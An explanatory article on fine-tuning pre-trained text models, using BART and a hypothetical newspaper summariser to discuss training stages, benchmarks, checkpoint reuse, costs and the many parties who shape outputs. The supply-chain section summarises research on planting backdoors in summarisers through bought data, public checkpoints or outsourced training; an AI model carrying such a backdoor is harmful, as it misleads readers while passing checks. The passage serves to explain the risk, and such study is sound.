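# Fine-tuning pre-trained text-generation models: how data changes their behaviour and who controls it

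## Checkpoints, fine-tuning and the people in the pipeline

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained neural network on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Developers use it to make most of the systems that summarise, translate or answer questions in text. They usually start with a finished network, often from another organisation and often free of charge, rather than training one from random numbers. This saves a great deal of money, and it also means that the system contains the work of many people its owner has never met.

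### How a model produces text

A sequence model is a neural network that reads or writes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Most common words are a single token, while a rare surname is split into several. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, then combines these with its own numbers, called parameters or weights, through multiplication and addition. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Most people work with smaller models. The median model that users downloaded in 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had 406 million parameters (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence*).

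A text-generation model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Barolo's example, the text so far is "The study found that", and a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It generates a whole summary this way, without the network ever looking up a fact.

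Training sets the parameters. The training program takes a stretch of real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, and computes the loss, which is high when the model gave that token a low probability. (Barolo describes it as how "surprised" the model is.) The program then shifts the parameters slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next stretch. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the training text, not the text's truth, fairness or tone, so whoever picks the text has a large say in what the model will write.

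Nearly all current text models use the Transformer, a design from 2017. Its central operation is attention. For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the match scores into weights, and adds up the values using those weights. In an article about a council and a builder, training can shape the parameters so that the numbers for the word "it" take in more from "council" than from "builder". The model runs several of these comparisons in parallel, and a small network then processes each position separately. Current large models repeat this block from 12 to more than 100 times. Attention alone ignores word order, so the model also adds a code for each token's position.

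Transformers come in three families, which differ in what each token may attend to. In an encoder-only model, such as Google's BERT, each token draws on the words on both sides of it. Developers train such a model to fill in hidden words, and they use it mostly to classify texts. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *BART* that it is poorly suited to generating text, because it predicts each missing token independently of the others. In a decoder-only model, such as GPT-3, each token draws only on what comes before it. These models can generate text because they need only the words already written to predict the next one. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder reads the whole input in both directions, and the decoder writes a new text from left to right while also attending to the encoder's result. This makes it a sequence-to-sequence model, which turns one text into another, as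 in translation or summarising. BART, which Lewis and colleagues built at Facebook AI, belongs to this family.

Longpre and colleagues found that, among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, encoder-decoder models like BART fell from 11.8% of downloads up to 2022 to 4.8% in 2025, while decoder-only models rose from 8.1% to 20.8%. It isn't obvious that decoder-only models are the better design. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds at Google DeepMind, at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models used computing power more efficiently in the first stage of training. After further training on instructions, the encoder-decoders did as well or better on a range of tasks and were considerably more efficient to run. The choice between them matters less for fine-tuning than one might expect, because either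 way a program adjusts parameters to lower a loss. BART is a convenient example because it is small, and its makers described its training in detail and tested it on news.

### The stages of training

A checkpoint is the saved parameters of a trained model. Anyone with the file and the matching software can run the model or continue training it.

The first and largest stage is pre-training, which uses general text without task labels. Facebook AI pre-trained BART on 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text by damaging passages and training the model to restore them. Decoder-only models are usually pre-trained to predict the next token, and developers call the result a base model. Barolo explains that a base model treats an instruction as more text to complete, so it may well answer a question with another question.

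Fine-tuning starts from the checkpoint and continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset. For a summariser, each example pairs an article with a summary written by a person. The article goes into the encoder, and the loss depends on how much probability the decoder assigns to each token of the summary. Some methods, such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small added set, but the resulting model still differs from the original.

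Post-training is the collective name for all the stages that turn a pre-trained checkpoint into a usable assistant or agent. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which texts a model has trained on, divides current practice into three kinds, with one particular method standing for the second:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on inputs paired with the outputs that somebody wants.
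- In preference training, of which direct preference optimisation is the best-known form, it trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better.
- In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers of its own, and a score from a second model or a checking program determines which kinds of answer become more probable.

People use the word "fine-tuning" loosely for all of these. A summariser that trains on articles and their summaries needs only the supervised kind.

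The later stages of training use far less computation than pre-training. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, reports the figures for GPT-3 and for InstructGPT, the instruction-following version that OpenAI made from it. They are given in petaflop/s-days, each of which is the amount of arithmetic that a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second completes in a day. Pre-training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, supervised fine-tuning 4.9 (about a seven-hundredth as much), and reinforcement learning 60. Yet the people OpenAI hired to compare answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The computing figures leave out the human work, and the raters were about 40 people, mostly English speakers, whose preferences may not match other people's. Even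 so, a small amount of training on chosen data clearly changed the model's behaviour, and for these raters the change mattered more than a hundredfold difference in size.

### Changes that leave the parameters alone

It's easy to confuse fine-tuning with other ways of changing a model's behaviour. A user can write a better prompt, the text that the model receives as input. A developer can add retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and pastes what it finds into the input. Or the operator can edit the system prompt, a fixed set of instructions placed before whatever the user types. All of these change the input but not the model's parameters, so the old behaviour returns if someone deletes the added text.

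The effects can still be large. Türkoğlu reports that GPT-3's accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose from 64.3% to 71.2% when researchers put worked examples into the prompt. He also describes a retrieval system that answered questions about world leaders from a copy of Wikipedia. With the 2016 copy, it answered correctly for 70% of the leaders of 2016 and 4% of those of 2018. The researchers could change its answers by swapping the copy, without retraining the part that generated them.

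A system prompt and fine-tuning differ in where the change sits, not in how strong it is, and this matters to anyone who wants to check a system. A system prompt is ordinary text that a suspicious editor with access to it can read in a minute. Fine-tuning produces a file of numbers that differ slightly from the old ones. If the new numbers make the model describe one politician more favourably than another, nobody will find that out by opening the file.

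### A newspaper and its summariser

Suppose a newspaper wants a short summary at the top of every article on its website and can spare one engineer for the work. The engineer downloads a BART checkpoint and fine-tunes it on article-summary pairs that the newspaper bought because its editors liked their style. An outside company then runs the model on its own servers. The model produces too many summaries for an editor to check each one against its article. This arrangement is ordinary, and it gives many people some influence over the summaries.

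The first people in the pipeline are the reporters, novelists and web writers who produced BART's 160 gigabytes of pre-training text. Their phrasing, errors and prejudices all shaped the model's parameters. Newer models draw on the work of far more people. Barolo gives the make-up of Dolma, a pre-training collection whose makers released it in full. Dolma holds three trillion tokens, and 85.3% of the data comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives the web.

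The publisher of the checkpoint, here Facebook AI, chose the text, ran the training and decided how much to disclose. BART is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download the checkpoint. Publishers of such models do not have to release the training data, and fewer now do. Longpre and colleagues found that models whose training data was disclosed and available accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and about 39% in 2025.

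Users often get a model from someone other than its original publisher. Volunteers and companies take well-known checkpoints, compress them or fine-tune them for some purpose, and upload the result under a new name. In the same count, three groups that mostly repackage models in this way had over 22% of recent downloads. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranges 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees, some many generations deep. An engineer who searches the site for a news summariser could easily download an adapted copy of an adapted copy, and the newspaper's list should then also include everyone who adapted it.

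The hosting site stores and delivers the file. When the AI chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, it said the site holds more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. A host can gain from its position without altering a file. According to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), the purchase will give Nvidia insight into which models are trending and which datasets customers download.

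The seller of the article-summary pairs influences the model's summaries more directly than any single author of web text, because the set is small and the model trains on it last. The newspaper may not know who wrote the summaries in the set. The seller could have paid freelancers to write them, collected them from other newspapers, or generated them with another model. Large developers also mix human-written and machine-made examples in their fine-tuning data.

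The engineer decides which pairs to keep, how long to train and when the result is good enough. Engineers usually make that last decision using ROUGE, a score that counts how many words and phrases a machine's summary shares with a human-written one. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) notes that ROUGE does not measure whether a summary is true. A summary can share most of its words with the reference and still be false because one word is wrong.

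The company that serves the model is the last in the pipeline. It holds the finished checkpoint, receives every article and sends back every summary. It could run a different checkpoint from the one the engineer delivered, or add a line to the input, and the newspaper would have only the summaries to judge by.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied this sort of pipeline from an attacker's side, with a news summariser among their examples. They list the same weak points that the newspaper has: data from outside, models from public repositories, other people's code, and training on somebody else's machines. They consider an attack through these channels realistic because training is so expensive that people outsource parts of it. This argument about incentives is reasonable, but we can't tell from it how often such attacks happen. They add that an attack could go unnoticed for some time if it plants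 a backdoor, meaning that the model behaves normally on almost all inputs and misbehaves only when the input has a certain feature.

A careless seller or a badly documented checkpoint could make the newspaper's summaries go wrong even if nobody in the pipeline is malicious. Malicious or not, each person matters according to what they can change in the summaries and who could notice. The engineer can change almost anything, but colleagues can ask to see the code and the data. The publisher of the checkpoint could have changed just as much, years before the newspaper downloaded it, and the newspaper has no colleague there who could show it the code and the data.

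## How BART is pre-trained and fine-tuned

The newspaper's engineer can learn how BART was made without a contact at Facebook AI, because Lewis and colleagues published the design, the training settings and the results of the alternatives they tried. BART dates from 2019 and is small by today's standards, which makes it easier to study.

### Encoder, decoder and cross-attention

BART stands for Bidirectional and Auto-Regressive Transformers, after the encoder that reads in both directions and the decoder that writes from left to right.

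Suppose an article has 600 tokens. In the large version of BART, the encoder turns it into 600 lists of 1,024 numbers, one list per token, and each list also carries information about the rest of the article. The encoder does this once. The decoder then runs once for every token of the summary. Each of its layers first attends to the summary so far and then performs cross-attention, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's final output:

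$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$ holds the decoder's queries, $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values computed from the article, and $d$ is the length of a query. Softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. If the summary so far is "The council rejected the", the query may closely match the article's words "planning application", and the values from those words then strongly influence the prediction of the next token.

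BART's design is close to BERT's apart from cross-attention. Lewis and colleagues report that BART has roughly 10% more parameters than a BERT model of equivalent size.

### Five ways to damage a passage

In pre-training, the encoder receives a damaged passage and the decoder learns to write out the original. Lewis and colleagues tried five kinds of damage. The table shows the effect of each on the passage "The council met on Monday. It rejected the plan. The builder will appeal." Each word counts as one token here, and a black bar stands for the mask, a special token that marks a gap.

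| Kind of damage | What the encoder receives |
|---|---|
| Token masking | The council █ on Monday. It rejected the █. The builder will appeal. |
| Token deletion | The council on Monday. It rejected the. The builder will appeal. |
| Text infilling | The council met on Monday. It █. The builder █ will appeal. |
| Sentence permutation | The builder will appeal. The council met on Monday. It rejected the plan. |
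| Document rotation | rejected the plan. The builder will appeal. The council met on Monday. It |

Token masking comes from BERT. Token deletion removes tokens without leaving a mask, so the model also has to predict where something is missing. Text infilling replaces each of several stretches of text with a single mask, whatever the stretch's length. The program draws the lengths from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3, which gives length $k$ the probability $3^k e^{-3}/k!$. About 22% of the stretches are two tokens long, another 22% are three, and 5% have length zero, which means the program inserts a mask where nothing is missing (as it did before "will" in the table). BART therefore has to predict how many tokens are missing, whereas an earlier model, SpanBERT, used one mask for each missing token, which showed the number.

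BERT could not train on most of these kinds of damage, because it predicts tokens at the positions of the input tokens. BART's decoder generates a separate text that doesn't have to line up with the input, so BART can train on any kind of damage.

The training target is always the undamaged passage. If $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are its tokens and $\tilde{x}$ is the damaged version, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, \tilde{x})$$

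Assigning the correct token a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and assigning it 0.01 adds 4.6. During training the decoder always receives the correct earlier tokens, even where its own prediction was wrong.

In the infilling example, most terms in the loss soon become small because cross-attention lets the decoder copy "The council met on Monday" from the input. It can't copy "rejected", which is missing from the damaged passage, and nothing there rules out "approved" or "postponed". The model can lower its average loss on such words only by giving more probability to whatever usually follows in similar text. The same loss therefore trains the model to copy from the input and to fill gaps with plausible words. A summariser constantly needs to copy, and filling in plausible words helps it write fluently but can also lead it to add claims that aren't in the article.

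### Which damage worked best

To compare the methods, Lewis and colleagues pre-trained smaller models, with six encoder layers and six decoder layers, for a million steps on the same books and Wikipedia text. They then fine-tuned each model in the same way on six tasks. They also rebuilt several rival methods in simplified form, including a plain left-to-right language model like GPT.

The table below covers four of the six tasks. In SQuAD, the model answers questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The F1 score measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, so higher is better. In ELI5, the model writes long answers to open questions, and in XSum and CNN/DailyMail it summarises news articles. For these last three tasks the table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 6 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing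 among six equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Pre-training method | SQuAD (F1) | ELI5 (perplexity) | XSum (perplexity) | CNN/DailyMail (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 76.7 | 21.40 | 7.00 | 6.56 |
| Token masking | 90.4 | 25.05 | 7.08 | 6.10 |
| Token deletion | 90.4 | 24.61 | 6.90 | 5.87 |
| Text infilling | 90.8 | 24.26 | 6.61 | 5.83 |
| Sentence permutation | 85.4 | 41.87 | 10.93 | 7.89 |
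| Document rotation | 77.2 | 53.69 | 17.14 | 10.59 |
| Infilling and permutation | 90.8 | 24.17 | 6.62 | 5.41 |

Text infilling gave the most consistent results. Rotation or permutation alone did badly, probably because a reordered passage still contains every word, so the decoder can mostly copy words instead of predicting missing ones. Adding permutation to infilling gave a clear improvement only on CNN/DailyMail.

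The plain language model performed best on ELI5. Lewis and colleagues suggest that BART is less effective when the input only loosely constrains the output, as when a short question calls for a long answer. An article constrains its summary much more tightly, so this weakness should matter little to the newspaper.

The rebuilt versions of competing models may be weaker than the originals. The one based on XLNet performed worse than XLNet, and Lewis and colleagues attributed part of the gap to features they had left out. The comparison is better evidence about the kinds of damage to the training text, which they tested within a single design, than about the competing models.

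### The large run

The model that Lewis and colleagues released has 12 layers in the encoder and 12 in the decoder. They pre-trained it with both infilling and permutation, masking 30% of the tokens in each document and shuffling all its sentences. They kept the shuffling because they hypothesised that a larger model would learn more from it, but they report no large model trained without it.

Training ran for 500,000 steps with a batch size of 8,000 passages, or four billion passages in all. Without repetition, the 160 gigabytes of text would supply only about 40 characters per passage, so the program must have gone through the same text many times.

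Comparing BART with RoBERTa, a BERT-type model trained with the same resources, is a fair way to check whether the decoder made BART worse at tasks that require no writing. Both models reached an F1 of 94.6 on SQuAD, and they were close on most other tests. The largest gap was on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical. BART scored 62.8 and RoBERTa 68.0.

### Fine-tuning for summaries, labels and translations

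Fine-tuning BART to summarise adds no new parts to the model. The loss has the same form as in pre-training, with the article in place of the damaged passage and the summary in place of the original. Lewis and colleagues added label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence by setting the target probability for the correct token at roughly 90% instead of 100%. To generate a summary, they used beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial summaries at each step instead of picking one token at random. They also blocked repeated three-token sequences.

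The BART paper likens summarising to reconstruction because both copy information from the input while changing its form. But reconstruction always requires the whole passage, so it never trains the model to leave anything out. BART has to learn what to omit by training on the article-summary pairs, which gives whoever sells the newspaper's pairs a good deal of influence over which facts reach readers.

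If the newspaper wanted to sort articles into sport, politics and business, the engineer would feed each article to both the encoder and the decoder. A small new classifier would then turn the decoder's output at the last token into a label. It would use the last token because only that position in the decoder can attend to the complete text.

Translation into English takes more work, since BART's pre-training text was English. Lewis and colleagues replaced the layer that turns tokens into numbers with a small new encoder, which learns to turn foreign words into input that BART can treat as damaged English. They first trained the new encoder with most of BART frozen, then briefly trained everything together. They tested the method on Romanian using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. With BART mostly frozen, it scored 36.29, below the comparison system's 36.80, but training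 everything raised the score to 37.96. The method also relied on extra machine-made translation pairs, and early results without them were worse.

### Scores on news summaries

The two news datasets contain different kinds of summary. CNN/DailyMail summaries stay close to the wording of the article, and copying the article's first three sentences, which requires no model, gets a ROUGE-1 score of 40.42 (ROUGE-1 counts shared single words). BART scored 44.16, a modest gain over copying, and the best earlier system in the comparison scored 43.33.

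XSum summaries rephrase the article heavily, and copying the first three sentences scores only 16.30. BART scored 45.14, and the best earlier system in the table scored 38.81. That system also started from a pre-trained checkpoint, BERT, so the six-point gap reflects different ways of using pre-training, along with other differences between the systems. Measuring the benefit of pre-training itself requires a controlled comparison with training from scratch.

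Lewis and colleagues also looked at summaries of news articles published after they had collected the pre-training text. They found the summaries fluent and generally accurate, with few phrases copied from the source. The model completed people's names correctly and placed the power company PG&E in California, a location the article extract did not mention. But it also attributed a study of coral reefs to the journal *Science*, which the source did not support. The PG&E summary reports a power cut to "millions of customers", while the extract printed beside it gives nearly 800,000, and Lewis and colleagues don't comment on the difference. In all of these cases the model wrote something that was not in the extract, and an editor would have to check the facts to find out which additions were correct.

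### What came after BART

T5, a Google encoder-decoder from the same period, made the method more uniform. Its pre-training also removes stretches of text, but the decoder writes only the missing pieces instead of the whole passage. For fine-tuning, according to Hugging Face's documentation, T5 treats every task as turning one text into another, and a prefix such as "summarize:" marks the task. T5 even generates classification labels as short texts.

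Instruction tuning took this further by fine-tuning one model on many tasks, each phrased as a request. The decoder-only models that now dominate are usually trained this way, so a user can ask one for a summary without first training a summariser. Zhang and colleagues attribute the move to decoder-only models mostly to the success of the GPT series, rather than to any inability of encoder-decoders. Their experiments suggest that decoder-only models did have one early advantage, because encoder-decoders were poor at following a prompt without examples until instruction tuning largely closed the gap. Zhang's team suspects that next-token pre-training is a better match for that kind of test.

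Hugging Face dropped the ready-made summarising and translating functions from version 5 of its Transformers library and recommends chat models instead, according to *Issue with summarization and translation pipeline*, a thread on the company's forum. Engineers can still load the older models directly, and many evidently do. In September 2026 the record for Facebook's *bart-large-cnn*, a BART checkpoint fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, listed 1.3 million downloads, although automated systems can download the same file repeatedly.

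One reason is that BART takes little compute to fine-tune and run. *DTO* (2026), a study of rewriting story endings, uses this checkpoint for that reason, as it has only 406 million parameters. However, the input can't exceed 1,024 tokens, so the newspaper's engineer would have to shorten or split long features. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) trained all of BART's parameters but only small LoRA additions for models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. BART also remains a standard point of comparison, and *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) tests it alongside Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. Evidence on how well it performs against other models is mixed. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026), a review, describes a comparison of five fine-tuned summarisers in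 which a BART model generalised best and Pegasus led on several metrics, but it also cites studies that favour decoder-only models.

Some developers have gone back to the encoder-decoder design for new models, often for speed. Microsoft's *Introducing Mu language model* (2025) describes Mu, a model with 330 million parameters that was built to run on a laptop's own chip and powers an assistant for changing Windows settings. The Decoder's *Microsoft has introduced an AI agent to the Windows Settings menu* reports that Mu's training included 3.6 million examples of such settings.

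*Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google built encoder-decoders from Gemma 2, a decoder-only model, instead of training them from scratch. The researchers copied Gemma 2's parameters into both an encoder and a decoder, let the encoder attend in both directions, and continued pre-training. After instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, a model with a 2-billion-parameter encoder and a 2-billion-parameter decoder averaged 46.1 on their tests, against 39.0 for the original 2-billion-parameter model. It has twice as many parameters as the original but needs about the same amount of computation to run. They also joined a 9-billion-parameter encoder to a 2-billion-parameter decoder, and argue that this combination suits summarising, where understanding the input often matters more than generating text. That is plausible, but their main benchmarks include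 no summarising task.

The successor, *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025), uses Gemma 3 and brings back something close to BART's infilling. The model was trained to restore missing stretches of text in five tasks. In one of them, the stretches average three tokens, while the most heavily weighted task hides three-quarters of the text in one piece. Before post-training, the largest version scored 81.7 on a test with inputs of 32,000 tokens, compared with 66.8 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, it scored 53.1, compared with Gemma 3's 65.7. The newspaper might well accept weaker recall in exchange for better handling of long inputs, because a summariser is given the article.

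The encoder-decoder design has also done well in diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that, for models that fill in blocks of 32 tokens, this design cuts pre-training compute from 9.6 to 7.8 times that of a comparable left-to-right model.

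Google released only the pre-trained checkpoints for T5Gemma 2, and its announcement leaves post-training for specific tasks to developers. A newspaper that chose T5Gemma 2 over BART would therefore still need the article-summary pairs it bought.

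## Why generation models start from a checkpoint

Whichever of these models the newspaper picks, someone else has paid for the pre-training. The engineer could instead set a Transformer's weights to random numbers and train it only on the bought pairs. Researchers built most of the early neural summarisers this way, which is why they needed very large sets of article-summary pairs. People who start from a checkpoint expect better text from fewer examples and less computing. Experiments largely support these expectations, although the saving in computing is easy to misdescribe and a badly matched checkpoint can make the results worse.

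### The same network from different starting points

A fair test of what pre-training adds keeps the network the same and changes only the numbers it starts with. Rothe, Narayan and Severyn (2019) ran such a test at Google in *Leveraging Pre-trained Checkpoints for Sequence Generation Tasks*, a study of more than 300 experiments. They built an encoder-decoder with 12 layers in each half and filled each half with either random numbers or parameters from a public checkpoint of BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, the smaller predecessor of GPT-3. Neither BERT nor GPT-2 has cross-attention, so that part (26 million of the 221 million parameters in the BERT version) had to start from random numbers.

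Their largest dataset, DiscoFuse, has 4.5 million training examples from Wikipedia and tests sentence fusion. Given "The council rejected the plan. The builder will appeal.", a model might write "The council rejected the plan, but the builder will appeal." The metric is SARI, which compares the output with both the input and a reference answer. It separately rates how well the model added, deleted and kept short sequences of words, then averages the three ratings on a scale up to 100. In the example, adding "but", dropping the first full stop and keeping the rest all raise the score. Copying both sentences unchanged would lower the score because nothing was added or deleted, even though the copy would share nearly all its words with the reference.

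| Starting parameters | All 4.5 million examples | 450,000 examples | 45,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.9 | 81.5 | 69.3 |
| BERT in both halves | 89.3 | 86.1 | 81.2 |
| RoBERTa, shared by both halves | 89.7 | 86.9 | 81.2 |
| Random encoder, GPT-2 decoder | 86.5 | 81.4 | 70.6 |

With all the data, the model started from BERT scored 2.4 points higher than the one started from random weights. That gain means more than it looks, because most of a correct fusion consists of words the model only has to keep, so even a weak model scores well. The share of outputs that exactly matched the reference rose from 58.3% to 63.9%. The RoBERTa version did slightly better still, but its encoder and decoder share parameters, so it has 152 million instead of 221 million. The BERT version is therefore the stricter comparison, and it leads to nearly the same conclusion.

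In translation from English to German, starting the encoder from BERT instead of random numbers raised the BLEU score from 26.0 to 30.1. Part of that gain only makes up for an unsuitable vocabulary. The BERT checkpoint came with 110,000 word pieces for more than a hundred languages, and the randomly started model had to use the same ones. A smaller Transformer, also started from random numbers but with a 32,000-piece vocabulary drawn from the translation data, scored 28.1. Rothe and colleagues then pre-trained their own BERT on English and German Wikipedia with that smaller vocabulary, and their score rose to 30.6. When both models use the smaller vocabulary, the pre-trained one scores about 2.5 points higher, and some of that may be due to its larger network.

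The results on XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, are the most relevant to the newspaper. The random start scored 30.9 on ROUGE-1, BERT in both halves scored 37.5, and the shared RoBERTa version scored 39.9. On CNN/DailyMail, the random start scored 35.8, which is worse than copying the first sentences of each article.

A higher ROUGE score doesn't guarantee an improvement that readers notice. Paid raters compared summaries of 40 XSum articles, two at a time, for information and fluency. They clearly preferred the RoBERTa version's summaries to the random start's, and the difference between RoBERTa and the human-written summaries was not statistically significant. But they showed no significant preference for a BERT version over the random start, even though its ROUGE-1 score was more than seven points higher. With only 40 articles, the comparison could have missed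 a real difference.

Starting from a checkpoint doesn't guarantee accuracy. In one of the printed examples, a man was jailed for 12 months for offensive Facebook comments about a boy who had been killed. The randomly initialised model gave his sentence as six years. The model started from RoBERTa gave three months, and the one started from BERT gave three years and added that he had admitted murdering a toddler, a false claim that could be libellous if published. All three outputs read smoothly despite the errors.

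### How many examples a checkpoint is worth

The DiscoFuse table also shows that a model started from a checkpoint needs less task data. With a tenth of the examples, the model started from RoBERTa scores 86.9, the same as a randomly initialised model trained on all of them, and the model started from BERT scores 86.1. With 45,000 examples, both checkpoint models score 81.2, while the randomly initialised model needs 450,000 to reach 81.5. For this task, a good checkpoint was therefore worth roughly a tenfold increase in data. The advantage also grows as the data shrinks. BERT's lead over random initialisation is 2.4 points with the full dataset, 4.6 with a tenth of it and 11.9 with a hundredth.

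Paying people to write even 45,000 article-summary pairs would be expensive. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used far fewer in *PEGASUS*. Their model, also called PEGASUS, is an encoder-decoder whose pre-training resembles summarising more closely than BART's does. The training program removes whole sentences from a document, choosing those that share the most words with the rest, and the model learns to write them. To see what pre-training contributed, the researchers compared a pre-trained version with 223 million parameters to the same design started from random numbers. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for eight of their twelve datasets, from the smallest to the largest.

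| Task | Examples in the dataset | No pre-training | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject lines for emails | 18,000 | 15.0 | 34.9 |
| Bills in the US Congress | 24,000 | 44.1 | 51.4 |
| Informal stories from Reddit | 42,000 | 15.9 | 24.4 |
| Scientific preprints | 215,000 | 35.6 | 34.8 |
| XSum | 226,000 | 30.8 | 39.8 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 311,000 | 38.3 | 41.8 |
| Patents | 1.3 million | 43.0 | 43.6 |
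| Headlines from single sentences | 4 million | 35.7 | 36.9 |

Without pre-training, the ROUGE-1 score on XSum is 30.8, close to the 30.9 that Rothe and colleagues got from their own randomly initialised model. Most of the large gains from pre-training are on the smaller datasets, and it makes little difference to ROUGE-1 when there are more than a million examples. Factors other than dataset size also matter, since XSum, where copying helps little, gains far more than CNN/DailyMail. On the scientific preprints, pre-training slightly lowered ROUGE-1 but raised the score for matching pairs of words from 8.0 to 10.2.

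The researchers then fine-tuned a larger PEGASUS, with 568 million parameters, on only the first few examples of each dataset. With 1,000 examples, it beat the best earlier published results on 6 of the 12 datasets. With 100, its summaries were about as good on 8 of the 12 as those of the model without pre-training, which had trained on the full datasets of 20,000 to 200,000 examples. Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 5. With 1,000 examples, PEGASUS averaged 3.4 on XSum, where the human-written summaries averaged 3.2, but only 2.7 on the Reddit stories, where the human-written ones averaged 3.3.

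These comparisons somewhat overstate the checkpoint's advantage. The model with few examples was more than twice as large as the one without pre-training. Zhang and colleagues also used scores on separate validation examples to decide when to stop training, so the work needed more labelled data than the headline number of examples. Even allowing generously for both, the newspaper could reasonably begin with a thousand or two good pairs in its house style, whereas training from random weights would need hundreds of thousands.

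### What it costs to train

The XSum training set has 204,045 pairs, so one pass over it covers about one 20,000th as many sequences as BART's pre-training, which processed four billion. Fine-tuning usually takes more than one pass. Rothe and colleagues trained on XSum for 200,000 steps of 128 pairs, or about 125 passes, which is still less than a hundredth of BART's total. The small-data runs of PEGASUS took at most 2,000 steps of 256 examples, one 8,000th as many sequences as its own pre-training. Sequences differ in length and models in size, so these ratios are only a rough guide to the computation required.

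On XSum, the randomly initialised model trained for the same 200,000 steps as the others, so someone who skips pre-training uses no more computing than someone who fine-tunes, but gets a worse summariser. A checkpoint saves computing for people who want the quality that pre-training brings and would otherwise have to do the pre-training themselves. Rothe and colleagues say that a model started from a checkpoint typically needs far fewer training steps, but they gave the different 12-layer versions the same number of steps on each task, so their results don't measure that saving.

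Training the largest models costs far more than a newspaper could afford. Epoch AI, which researches the resources behind AI, estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, cost $490 million. The estimate covers all of the model's training, not just pre-training, and relies partly on vague public statements from xAI. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, puts the most expensive run at about ten times the cost of GPT-4's, still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 a year.

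The final training run is also only part of the expense, since developers first pay for experiments and for models they never release. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that final runs made up about 10% of this spending for OpenAI in 2024, 12% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% for its rival MiniMax. These costs help explain why companies made 87 of the notable models of 2025 and universities on their own made one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

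The newspaper doesn't need a frontier model, and small ones have become cheap to pre-train. For *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, pre-trained models with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. At the chip speeds and rental prices that Epoch AI assumes in its spending estimates, one such run would cost about $1,500 to $7,000, which a newspaper could afford. It would have more trouble collecting and cleaning 200 billion tokens of text, paying for failed attempts and finding someone who knows how to do it. At this size, a free checkpoint mostly saves the newspaper labour and the need for expertise, and only a little money on computing.

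### Why so little further training is enough

Filling a gap in a news story and summarising the story require much of the same knowledge. Both depend on working out whom "she" refers to, which verbs go with which nouns, and how a report of a court case is usually structured. If pre-training has already set the parameters to handle this, fine-tuning only has to teach the model what to select and what style to write in.

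Rothe and colleagues found some evidence for this by copying only part of a checkpoint into a model. On XSum, a BERT encoder with a random decoder scored 38.4, while a random encoder with a BERT decoder scored 32.4, hardly better than using no checkpoint, so most of the benefit came from the encoder, which reads the article. On DiscoFuse, copying only the table that turns tokens into numbers gave a SARI score of 87.1, against 86.9 for a fully random start. Copying only the layers gave 87.5, and copying both gave 89.3. The layers seem to depend on the particular numbers they were trained on, so copying either part alone helps little.

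Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried to measure how much is left to learn. Ordinary fine-tuning may adjust each of a model's $D$ parameters separately. They allowed training to adjust only $d$ numbers, where $d$ is far smaller than $D$:

$$\theta^{D} = \theta_0^{D} + P(\theta^{d})$$

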